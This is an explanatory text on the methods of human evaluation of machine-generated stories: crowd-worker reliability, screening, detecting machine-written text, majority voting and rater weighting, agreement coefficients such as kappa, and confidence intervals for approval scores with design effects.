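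|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| Relevance | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Enjoyment | 3.69 | 2.96 |

The teachers spent longer on the GPT-2 stories, an average of 87 seconds against 70, because they were trying to work out what the author had meant. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, so a worker who rates only one or two doesn't reach that point.

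Teachers also disagree. Two of them discussed 60 stories on which their ratings had differed most. About a fifth of the disagreements were lapses of attention. Some came from slang, which one teacher marked down as bad grammar and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was.

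Rating 200 stories three times each cost $144 with workers and $187.50 with teachers. Three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, gave similar results for $262.50. But if 42% of the workers' ratings are too hasty to use, each usable rating costs about 41 cents, compared with 31 cents for the teachers and 44 cents for those from Upwork. Finding teachers takes more of the researchers' time, though, and the Upwork ratings took about a week to collect.

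### Screening for careful workers

Researchers who need many raters can try to find careful ones first. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge document summaries. They started with 200 people who had an acceptance rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks. Each person judged three summaries by answering six yes/no questions, including whether the summary was grammatical, whether it was coherent, and whether everything in it came from the document. The researchers compared these answers with their own. One summary came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

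The attention check eliminated 62 workers. Of the rest, 8 answered everything correctly, 18 made one mistake, and 112 disagreed with the researchers more than once. Some of those 112 may have been careless, but others may have held a different view of a debatable question, such as whether a summary had captured the most important information.

The 26 successful workers could then do a longer task of about an hour, and 12 of them (6% of the original 200) finished it. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12.

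In a later task, eight of the 12 agreed with one another far more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than did 276 workers who had passed only the platform's filters (0.08). But agreement doesn't prove that they were right. Zhang and colleagues compared the selected workers' scores with those of experts on 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show whether the workers agreed with the experts.

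A more recent study had a similar yield. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers score machine translations into English from 0 to 100 by how well they expressed the meaning of a human translation. One group read the machine translations and another listened to them. About a fifth of the items in each task were checks, either exact repeats of earlier items or copies in which the researchers had replaced some words at random. Reliable workers should give a repeat the same score and a damaged copy a lower one. Only 42 of 225 workers passed in the reading group and 48 of 242 in the listening group, just under 20% of each. The test was statistical and rested on about 20 items per task, so some careful but inconsistent workers probably failed it.

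The researchers had included a second human translation among the machine ones, and surprisingly, it came last in both groups even in the ratings that survived screening. Haq and colleagues think the workers preferred literal translations that stayed close to the wording they were comparing with. If careful workers share that preference, screening out people who don't read won't remove it.

### Recognising machine-written text

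In many evaluations, raters judge whether a person wrote the text. Clark, August and colleagues tested how well Mechanical Turk workers can do this in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). Each of 780 workers read five texts of a little over 100 words, some by people and some by GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3. The texts were stories, news articles or recipes. Workers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with GPT-3, the same as guessing. In the GPT-3 groups, about two thirds of their answers were "human", although people wrote only half the texts.

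The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three kinds of brief training before the GPT-3 task:

- Written advice on what to look for, such as repetition and factual errors, raised accuracy to 52%.
- Three practice texts, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation, raised it to 55%.
- The same practice texts paired with a human or machine counterpart raised it to 53%.

Only the improvement to 55% was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Training did change what workers looked at. About a quarter of the reasons untrained workers gave concerned the text's content, and nearly half concerned its form, such as spelling and style. After the practice texts, half the reasons concerned content.

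Four years later, some people were very good at recognizing machine-generated text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers through Upwork to read 300 non-fiction articles of several hundred words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and language models from 2024 wrote the rest. The majority vote of five experts was wrong about only one article. Four other people, who rarely used language models or did not use them for writing, rated the first 60 articles and did no better than chance, although they were confident in their answers.

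The researchers chose the experts for their accuracy. One of the first five people they hired, who edited machine-written text every day, did almost perfectly. The researchers then found ten more people with similar experience. Five of them passed a trial of five difficult articles, and four of those five went on to classify at least 90% of the first 60 articles correctly. Six of the ten did not qualify, so experience was not enough on its own. Results on the first 60 articles also make the experts look better than they are, because the researchers used those articles to choose most of the group. But the other 240 articles were new to everyone, and the vote made its only mistake on one of them.

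Individual experts could still fail badly. One relied on slang and contractions as signs of a human writer and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model. The same expert caught none of the articles that o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid the usual giveaways.

These results may differ from those of Clark and colleagues for several reasons. The newer texts were longer, and the models repeatedly used certain words and sentence patterns that regular users learn to spot. Russell and colleagues also required a paragraph of explanation for every article, which is hard to write without reading the article. But their less experienced raters did the same task with the same articles and still failed, so experience with machine-written text probably mattered a good deal.

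There is less evidence on fiction. In a pilot with 30 generated stories, four inexperienced people caught 62.5% of them, and the only expert caught about 97%. The human stories came from Reddit and contained slang and words in capitals, which made the task easier.

Given these results, GPT-4o's articles would have had an approval score of 43% on "Did a human write this?" among the less experienced raters, and the human ones about 48%. Among the experts, the scores would have been 7% and 97%. A system's score on this question can therefore depend more on who the raters were than on the text. Raters who are good at spotting machine-written text also aren't necessarily good judges of whether it is consistent or enjoyable, and they may mark it down just because they recognise it.

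### Workers who use language models

Some workers have a language model do the task for them. The best-known measurements are of writing tasks and date from 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33–46% had used a language model.

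A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the rate of language model use at about a third on the research platform Prolific. They then tested ways to reduce it in an experiment with 720 workers. The estimated rate fell from 28% with no intervention to 16% when they directly asked workers not to use a language model and also made copying harder, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Asking workers to write "in your own words" made no significant difference. Of 31 workers whose answers contained strong evidence of a language model, such as text copied from the ChatGPT page, only 11 admitted using one.

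These percentages don't apply directly to yes/no questions. Clicking an answer takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less work to avoid. But reading two long stories is a lot of work, and a click has no writing style that could reveal the use of an assistant. The 2023 obstacles are also weaker now, because many assistants can read images and no longer need the user to copy anything.

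If workers use a language model, their answers might look better. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the machine-written summaries kept more of the important keywords but were more alike. In an evaluation, three workers who consulted the same model would tend to give the same answer, which researchers might mistake for reliable human agreement.

Platforms generally respond by vetting workers at sign-up, letting researchers state whether workers may use AI tools, and removing those who break the rules. Some companies also offer access to workers they have already screened. These measures make cheating riskier, but they can't show how a worker arrived at a particular yes answer.

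### Reference texts, pay and expert raters

Defenders of crowd evaluation can point to several remedies, the simplest of which is to include human-written reference texts. These give workers a standard and also test them. If workers don't rate human stories above obviously worse ones, their ratings can't be trusted. But this test works only if the human texts are better, as they were when the competitor was GPT-2. With a stronger system, equal scores could mean that the workers were careless or that the stories were equally good. Deliberately damaged copies, like those Haq and colleagues used, avoid this ambiguity because they are worse than the original, whether a person or a model wrote it.

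Better pay is fair to workers but doesn't guarantee careful reading. Karpinska and colleagues and Akoury and colleagues both set their prices to give $14–15 an hour, and many of their workers still rushed. Neither group tried different rates, so lower pay might have been worse. But a higher price per task also rewards rushing. Paying for something that requires reading, such as a written explanation, probably works better. Freelancers who wrote explanations for Russell and colleagues earned about $15–30 an hour. Very low pay may also make screening less effective. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for a qualification test that took about half an hour, and good workers may have decided not to bother.

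Expert raters cost only a little more than a crowd, and the case for them is strongest for questions that careful reading can answer, such as whether a story contradicts itself. The case is weaker for enjoyment, since the three teachers agreed no better than chance on how enjoyable a story was and are a poor sample of the public. A crowd still makes sense when researchers want to know whether the public would like a story. Karpinska and colleagues recommend limiting how many items each worker can rate, testing workers' English, giving them practice items so they can settle on a standard, and removing those who answer too quickly.

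## Several raters per item: votes and agreement

Even careful raters make mistakes, so researchers usually collect several answers per item. Many then take a *majority vote*, giving each item the answer that more than half of its raters chose. This can remove a lot of error, but only under conditions that story evaluations often don't meet.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time, and one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority of three raters is right if all three are right, which happens 51.2% of the time (0.8³), or if exactly two are, which happens 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong). The total is 89.6%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

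| Each rater is right | One rater | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% of the time | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% of the time | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Majority voting improves accuracy when raters are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time. If each rater is right 60% of the time, five raters cost five times as much as one but remove only about a fifth of the errors. At 40%, three raters do worse than one because the majority is usually wrong.

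Adding a fourth rater to a majority vote of three doesn't make the vote more accurate, because four raters can split 2–2. If each rater is right 80% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, the vote is right 89.6% of the time with either three or four raters.

The calculation assumes that the question has a right answer, as "Does any statement in this story contradict an earlier one?" usually does. It makes little sense to say that a rater gets "Is this story enjoyable?" right 60% of the time, because that question has no right answer.

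It also assumes that raters err independently, which fails when some stories are harder to judge than others. Most people who skim the story about Dana and her brother, for example, will miss the same contradiction. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on three quarters of the stories, and 35% of the time on the remaining quarter, which contain slips like this one. Their average is still 80%, but three raters now reach only 81.5%, and five reach 80.8%. Adding more raters would move the figure toward 75%, because the vote would get the easy stories right and the hard ones wrong.

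### Crowd workers compared with experts

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each item in five language tasks that experts had already labeled. In the yes/no task, workers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump" but not from a sentence about a government's plan to raise oil prices. The majority vote matched the experts' answers 89.7% of the time. This is close to the best one could expect, since the experts agreed with one another on 91% of one part of the dataset and 96% of another.

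In another task, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages, and their vote differed from the experts' answer only once. On that passage, nine of the ten workers correctly rejected the experts' answer, which labelled the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

The study's best-known result is that four non-experts are as good as one expert. Workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, and for how positive or negative they were. Six experts had rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues checked how many workers' ratings they had to average to match a single expert's correlation with the other experts. Four workers were enough overall, but the number varied a lot between emotions. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven, surprise took nine, and even ten were not enough for fear.

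So four is an average for one task, not a ratio that applies generally. The task also suited crowd workers, because a headline takes seconds to read and averaging numerical ratings cancels out differences in how people use a scale. Neither advantage applies to a yes/no question about the plot of a 2,000-word story.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A majority vote gives a careful reader and someone who clicks at random equal weight. If a researcher knew how accurate each rater was, the better ones could count for more. A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, while one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. Odds from independent raters multiply, so five 60% raters who agree have combined odds of about 7.6 to 1, and a single 90% rater who disagrees should still outvote them. This assumes that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that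 each rater is equally accurate on both. A rater who is right half the time has odds of 1 to 1 and doesn't affect the result.

The difficulty is that nobody can measure accuracy without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one. For a question such as "Is this story consistent?", their method works like this:

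1. Start with a guess about each story, such as the share of its raters who said yes. If two out of three did, treat the story as 67% likely to be consistent.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each rater says yes to consistent stories and how often to inconsistent ones. Also estimate what share of all the stories are consistent.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each story is consistent.
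4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure". Computers have since made it fast, and ready-made software, such as Toloka's *DawidSkene*, alternates between the same two estimates.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example of step 3. Applied to stories, it assumes that 20% contain a contradiction and that the three raters have these rates:

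| | Reports a contradiction when there is one | Reports a contradiction when there is none | Answer for this story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 40% | Contradiction |
| Ben | 65% | 30% | Contradiction |
| Cleo | 90% | 20% | No contradiction |

The probability that a story has a contradiction and gets these three answers is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The probability that it has none and gets them is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The second figure is 89% of the sum of the two, so the story probably has no contradiction, although the majority reported one. This is partly because contradictions are rare in the example. But even if half the stories had one, Cleo's answer would still be more likely to be correct, with a probability of 66%.

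The method uses two rates for each rater instead of a single accuracy figure, so it can correct for bias. A rater who says yes 90% of the time whether or not a story is consistent has no influence on the result. The method reverses the answers of a rater who is always wrong, so they are as useful as those of a rater who is always right.

Researchers who have expert answers for some of the items can measure each worker's rates directly instead of guessing them. When Snow and colleagues did this, accuracy improved over simple voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on a task of judging the order of events.

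Weighting is harder to apply to story evaluations. It needs enough answers from each rater to estimate their error rates, and on Mechanical Turk most workers may rate only one or two stories. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most of them skim and miss the contradictions, the initial guesses will be wrong, and the method will mark the one careful reader as unreliable. On questions of taste, it gives less weight to people with unusual preferences, as if they had made errors.

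### How voting changes the score

Researchers can calculate an approval score from all the individual answers or from one majority answer per story. The two scores can be very different, as these examples with three raters per story show:

| Answers | Score from all answers | Score from majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Every story gets two yes answers and one no | 67% | 100% |
| Every story gets one yes answer and two no | 33% | 0% |
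| 80% of stories get three yes answers, and 20% get none | 80% | 80% |

If these were three systems, the first would score higher than the third on majority votes but lower on individual answers. Both rankings are valid because the scores measure different things. The score from all answers estimates how likely a random rater is to approve of a random story, while the score from majority votes estimates how many stories most of a small panel would approve of.

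The majority score also depends on the number of raters per item. If every story appeals to 60% of people, the score from all answers will be about 60% however many raters there are, but the majority score will be about 65% with three raters, 68% with five, and close to 100% with several hundred. A study therefore needs to report which method it used, and majority scores are not comparable between studies that used different numbers of raters per item.

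*Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) used majority votes to evaluate a Korean chatbot that phones older people who live alone. Five workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, the same two questions that Google's researchers used for Meena. All five rated a suggestion to take a short nap as specific, three out of five rated "That's good. Did you eat well?" as specific, and two out of five rated "I'll call you later" as specific. The majority vote therefore labeled both the nap suggestion and the question about eating as specific, and "I'll call you later" as not specific, although it got only one vote fewer than the question.

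### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer about the same item. If three raters split 2–1 on a story, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that story is 33%.

Percent agreement can be high even if nobody reads the stories. Two people who say yes 90% of the time at random will both say yes 81% of the time and both say no 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this by measuring how far raters agree beyond chance:

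(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Fleiss' kappa on a yes/no question, chance agreement is the square of the overall share of yes answers plus the square of the share of no answers. Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same, with a small correction for the number of answers. With 300 yes/no answers, the two normally differ by at most about 0.003. Alpha is more flexible because it allows items to have different numbers of raters, and on a rating scale it can count 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

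In the Re3 study's comparison with Rolling, 79% of the 600 answers about whether a human wrote the stories were yes, so chance agreement was about 66%. The kappa of 0.06 implies that workers agreed about 68% of the time, hardly more than chance. If one worker judged a story to be machine-written, the probability that another worker agreed was about 26%, compared with 21% of answers across all the stories.

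### When nearly every answer is yes

The same percent agreement can give very different values of kappa. Suppose raters agree 84% of the time. If half of all answers are yes, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.34 ÷ 0.50, or 0.68. If 90% are yes, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), a paper in a nursing journal, discusses this as a paradox and mentions the convention that anything above 0.6 is high agreement. The first kappa meets that standard, while the second is far below it.

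If 100 stories get two raters each and 90% of the answers are yes, 20 of the 200 answers are no. If the raters disagree on 16 stories, those account for 16 of the no answers, and the other four come from two stories that both raters rejected. So when one rater said no, the other agreed in only 4 cases out of 20. If half of the answers were no and the raters still disagreed on 16 stories, the other would have agreed in 84 cases out of 100. The raters in the first case have a kappa of 0.11. They agree mainly because most answers are yes, and they hardly agree at all about which stories are bad.

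But kappa can also fall when the raters are just as good as before. Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, so they agree 82% of the time. Kappa is 0.64 if half the stories are consistent and 0.25 if 95% are. (Passonneau and Carpenter give −0.053 for the second case, but their calculation uses 90% as the rate of agreement rather than the raters' accuracy.) Kappa will therefore tend to fall when a system improves until nearly all its stories are consistent.

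Another coefficient, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, is less sensitive to this. At 84% agreement, it would be 0.68 if half the answers were yes and 0.80 if 90% were yes. However, 0.80 could mislead readers into thinking that raters can reliably identify the bad stories. Publishing the share of yes answers and the percent agreement along with any coefficient is more informative, because readers can then do the calculation above.

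Bae and colleagues' results show the effect. Agreement was 85.2% on whether a reply made sense and 66.5% on whether it was specific, but alpha was slightly lower for sense (0.41) than for specificity (0.45). More replies made sense (94%) than were specific (77.5%). The figures for specificity don't fit the usual definitions, though. Chance agreement on a yes/no question is at least 50%, so if 66.5% of pairs of ratings agreed, alpha could not be higher than 0.33. Perhaps the researchers defined agreement differently, for example as the share of replies on which all five workers gave the same answer.

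An even more lopsided case is *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Mooney and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions about why characters in five-sentence stories do things. In one story, Cam orders a pizza, and a worker's answer to why he ordered it was "Cam was hungry." Three new workers rated each of 1,392 such answers on two 5-point scales, one for grammar and one for whether it was a valid answer that made sense with the story. By majority, 99.07% were grammatical and 95.47% were valid. The weighted kappa was 0.88 for grammar and 0.81 for validity.

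These coefficients are very high, but only about 13 of the answers were ungrammatical, so the figure for grammar depends on very few cases. If the workers had judged each answer yes or no, and 1% of their judgments were no, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they split 2–1 on about 5 of the 1,392 answers. If they had split on 10, kappa would be 0.76, and if they had split on 20, it would be 0.52. In all three cases, the workers would have been unanimous on more than 98% of the answers.

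The actual ratings used a five-point scale, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Two workers whose ratings were one step apart counted as 92% in agreement. The weighted kappa of 0.88 is therefore not comparable to the kappas from Re3's questions. It also doesn't show that workers would be good at spotting bad grammar in a set that contained more of it. The study is better evidence that people can judge short texts consistently (the answers averaged fewer than eight words). The figure for validity has a firmer basis because about 63 answers were invalid.

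### Disagreement as information

Voting and weighting both treat disagreement as error, but some of it comes from real differences between readers or from a text that readers can reasonably interpret in more than one way. Once researchers have reduced three answers to one, nobody can tell what caused the disagreement.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, argue for keeping every answer with an anonymous rater identifier. They point out that datasets typically have three to five answers per item, which researchers merge before publishing, and often lack identifiers. To show what this loses, they ran simulations with real ratings, including a set in which 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They simulated one model that reproduced human judgments well and a worse one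 with 30% of its answers changed at random. Telling the two apart took 5,000 human ratings when they compared the most common answer for each conversation, but 1,000 when they compared the full distribution of answers, which preserves the difference between a 51–49 split and a 95–5 split.

These simulated models predicted people's judgments and didn't write anything, so the numbers don't transfer to story evaluation, but the advantage of keeping the full distribution probably does. Rater identifiers are useful too, because they show whether the single no on many stories always comes from the same strict rater. They also let the analysis account for repeated ratings by the same person. When the simulation ignored that the same people had rated many conversations, the difference between the models looked more certain than it was.

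Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021) went further in *Fabula Entropy Indexing* and used disagreement itself as the measurement. A story's fabula is the full sequence of events that a reader infers from the text. They reasoned that readers of a coherent story will form similar pictures of what happened and so give similar answers to questions about it, while readers of an incoherent story will have to guess. For example, if a story describes a man as short but later says he hit his head on the top of a doorframe, readers will probably disagree about his height.

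The index is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a share *p* of readers answers yes to a question, the question's entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, 0.47 when readers split 90–10, and 1 when they split 50–50. A story's score is the average entropy of its questions, which researchers can calculate without knowing the right answers. Lower scores are supposed to mean greater coherence.

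The index has two versions. One uses questions about how events connect across major plot points, such as "Do the events in line 3 contradict events in line 2?" The other uses questions about descriptions, such as whether the word "tall" in one line contradicts information in another.

To test the descriptive version, Castricato and colleagues took nine short human-written texts and recruited people to damage copies by replacing some adjectives and adverbs with their opposites. For the version about events, they generated nine plots from *Plotto*, a published catalogue of plot points, and shuffled the events in copies. Four other people wrote 10 to 15 questions for each story. The researchers then recruited 180 readers through Prolific, half for each version. Each reader saw three stories, either all original or all damaged, so each story had about 15 readers.

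The damaged stories had higher average entropy on both versions, as expected. Castricato and colleagues did not test whether the differences were significant, arguing that such tests are undefined for entropy. This seems mistaken, since each story has a single score and an ordinary significance test could compare the scores of the nine originals with those of their damaged copies. With so few stories, the result is encouraging but not conclusive. None of the stories was longer than 10 sentences, and longer ones would need many more questions.

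The method also needs more readers than most evaluations have. With three readers, a question's entropy can only be 0 or 0.92. High entropy can also come from either an incoherent story or careless readers, because random clicking raises it too. Deliberately ambiguous stories would also score badly. If an author leaves open whether a ghost was real, readers who understood the story will still disagree about it.

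The opposite problem arises because the index ignores which answer readers agree on. If everyone says yes to "Do the events in line 3 contradict events in line 2?", the question's entropy is 0, the same as if everyone had said no. An obvious contradiction can therefore improve a story's score. Counting the yes answers would correct this, but it would turn these questions back into ordinary property questions.

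## The approval score and its confidence interval

A confidence interval is a range around the approval score that accounts for chance in the selection of stories and workers. The formula in most textbooks works badly when nearly every answer is yes. It also treats three answers about one story as if they were about three different stories.

In a hypothetical study, a system writes 100 stories, one for each of 100 prompts. Three workers answer "Is this story consistent?" about each story, and 240 of the 300 answers are yes, so the approval score is 80%.

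### The textbook interval

Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If the true score is *p*, a single answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *N* independent answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the true one. (The true score here is the percentage of yes answers that an unlimited number of similar workers would give to an unlimited number of stories from the same system.) Nobody knows *p*, so the textbook method uses the observed 80% instead:

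√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 300) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

In a normal distribution, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 4.5 points, or 75.5% to 84.5%. This is the Wald interval.

Suppose 100 workers each judge a different story and all say yes. The standard error is √(1 × 0 ÷ 100), which is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This would mean the system never writes an inconsistent story, which 100 answers cannot establish. With 98 yes answers out of 100, the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, although no score can exceed 100%.

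### Wilson's interval and the exact interval

Both problems arise because the method calculates the standard error from the observed score. Edwin Wilson's 1927 method instead calculates a standard error from each possible true score, and keeps that score in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For example, a true score of 75.1% would give a standard error of 2.5 points. The observed 80% is exactly 1.96 standard errors above 75.1%, so 75.1% is the lower limit.

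There is no need to test the scores one by one, because the algebra gives a formula. The centre of the interval is

(240 + 1.92) ÷ (300 + 3.84) = 79.6%

and the margin on each side is

1.96 ÷ 303.84 × √(300 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.96) = 4.5 points

The interval is 75.1% to 84.1%. The extra numbers come from 1.96² = 3.84, and they move the centre slightly towards 50%.

A third method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the exact probabilities of each number of yes answers instead of the normal distribution. Its lower limit is the true score at which 240 or more yes answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the one at which 240 or fewer would. The three methods give these intervals:

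| Method | 240 yes out of 300 | 98 out of 100 | 100 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 75.5–84.5% | 95.3–100.7% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 75.1–84.1% | 93.0–99.4% | 96.3–100% |
| Exact | 75.0–84.4% | 93.0–99.8% | 96.4–100% |

The choice makes a difference of at most half a point in the invented study, but it matters a lot for questions such as "Is this text grammatical?", where a good system gets nearly all yes answers.

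### How often the intervals contain the truth

A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of studies, a share that statisticians call its coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of each method and found that the Wald interval's is often too low and changes erratically. If the true score is 80%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 answers but only 92.8% with 98, so more data can make the interval less reliable. With 100 answers, coverage is 95.2% for a true score of 89.4%, and 91.1% for a true score of 89.3%. (Brown and colleagues give these figures for scores of 20%, 10.6% and 10.7%, but swapping yes and no changes nothing.)

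Coverage jumps because the number of yes answers has to be a whole number. If 94 of 100 answers are yes, the Wald interval starts at 89.35%, so it contains 89.4% but not 89.3%. When the true score is about 89.3%, this result occurs roughly 4% of the time, so coverage is about 4 points lower at 89.3% than at 89.4%. For a true score of 99.5%, the same effect lowers coverage from 94.5% with 591 answers to 79.2% with 592.

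Wilson's interval also has coverage well below 95% for some true scores near 0% and 100%, but elsewhere its coverage stays close to 95%. For example, with one no in 100 answers, the interval ends at 99.82%. If the true score is slightly higher than that, the interval misses it whenever there is at least one no, which happens about 16% of the time.

The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, but Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%, which makes it wider than necessary. For up to 40 answers, they recommend Wilson's interval or a similar one based on Bayesian statistics. For more than 40, they recommend a shortcut by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, which adds two yes and two no answers and then applies the textbook formula. In the invented study, the shortcut uses 242 yes answers out of 304 and gives an interval of 75.1%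 to 84.1%, the same as Wilson's method. Wilson's method is safer for very high scores, because the shortcut's upper limit goes past 100% when all 100 out of 100 answers are yes.

Some statisticians disagreed in replies published with the article. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta also preferred too much coverage to too little, and pointed to newer exact methods that give shorter intervals than Clopper and Pearson's. Brown and colleagues answered that these intervals were still up to 8–10% longer on average than the ones they recommended. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, and no stricter guarantee is possible.

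Their argument is stronger for approval scores, because the exact interval's guarantee holds only if the answers are independent, and three answers about the same story are not.

More recent simulations support the choice of Wilson's method. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) studied language models' scores on tests with right and wrong answers, which work mathematically like yes/no answers. They chose 100 true success rates at random and, for each rate, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Wilson's intervals did well, and the exact ones were again too wide.

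### Three answers about the same story

Some stories are plainly consistent and others plainly aren't, so one worker's answer about a story helps predict another's. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the correlation between two workers' answers about the same story. It is 0 if one answer doesn't help predict the other and 1 if the answers are always the same.

Suppose the votes in the invented study were as follows:

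| Votes | Number of stories |
|---|---|
| Three yes | 60 |
| Two yes, one no | 26 |
| One yes, two no | 8 |
| Three no | 6 |

Comparing each of the 60 no answers with the other two answers about the same story gives 120 comparisons. The other answer is also no in 52 of them, or 43%, while 20% of all answers are no. So a no from one worker raises the chance of a no from another worker on the same story by 23 points out of a possible 80, which makes ρ 0.29.

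The estimate of ρ is also the study's Fleiss' kappa. Workers agree 77.3% of the time and would agree 68% of the time by chance, so kappa is (77.3 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.29. When every story has the same number of raters, a researcher can therefore use the published kappa of a yes/no question to estimate ρ.

Statistical software usually estimates ρ in a slightly different way, which *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* describes. It compares the variation between stories (BMS, the between-story mean square) with the variation between answers about the same story (WMS, the within-story mean square):

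ρ = (BMS − WMS) ÷ (BMS + (*K* − 1) × WMS)

*K* is the number of raters per story. In the invented study, BMS is 0.256 and WMS is 0.113, so ρ is 0.30. This differs slightly from kappa because this method divides the variation between stories by 99 instead of 100.

For yes/no answers, ρ depends on how common the yes answers are. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, therefore recommends estimating ρ separately for each arm. In a text evaluation, this means a separate estimate for each system and each question. The guide also warns that the estimate is often very imprecise when there are few groups. Even with 100 stories, the data above are compatible with values of ρ from about 0.1 to nearly 0.5.

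### The design effect

The correlation makes the approval score less certain. Write *v* for the variance of a single answer, *p*(1 − *p*). The sum of *K* answers about one story has a variance made up of *K* terms of *v*, one for each answer, and *K*(*K* − 1) terms of ρ*v*, one for each ordered pair of answers. Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of the story's average:

(*v* ÷ *K*) × (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

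If the answers were independent, the variance would be only *v* ÷ *K*. The factor 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ is the *design effect*. With three raters and a ρ of 0.3, it is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6.

The 300 answers therefore carry as much information as 300 ÷ 1.6, or about 188, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.6, from 2.3 to 2.9 points, and the Wald interval widens to 74.3–85.7%. Wilson's formula, applied to 150 yes answers out of 187.5, gives a better interval of 73.7–85.1%. Epidemiologists make similar corrections because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. *Confidence interval methods for antimicrobial resistance surveillance data*, for example, compares the ordinary Wilson interval with a version that allows for differences between facilities.

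Researchers can also get the wider interval without estimating ρ, by using each story's percentage of yes answers (100%, 67%, 33% or 0%). The standard deviation of these 100 percentages is 29.2 points. Dividing it by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 2.92 points and the same interval of 74.3% to 85.7%.

The design effect also limits what extra raters can achieve. If ρ is 0.3 and the score is 80%, the margins are:

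| Stories | Raters per story | Answers | Margin on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 4.5 points |

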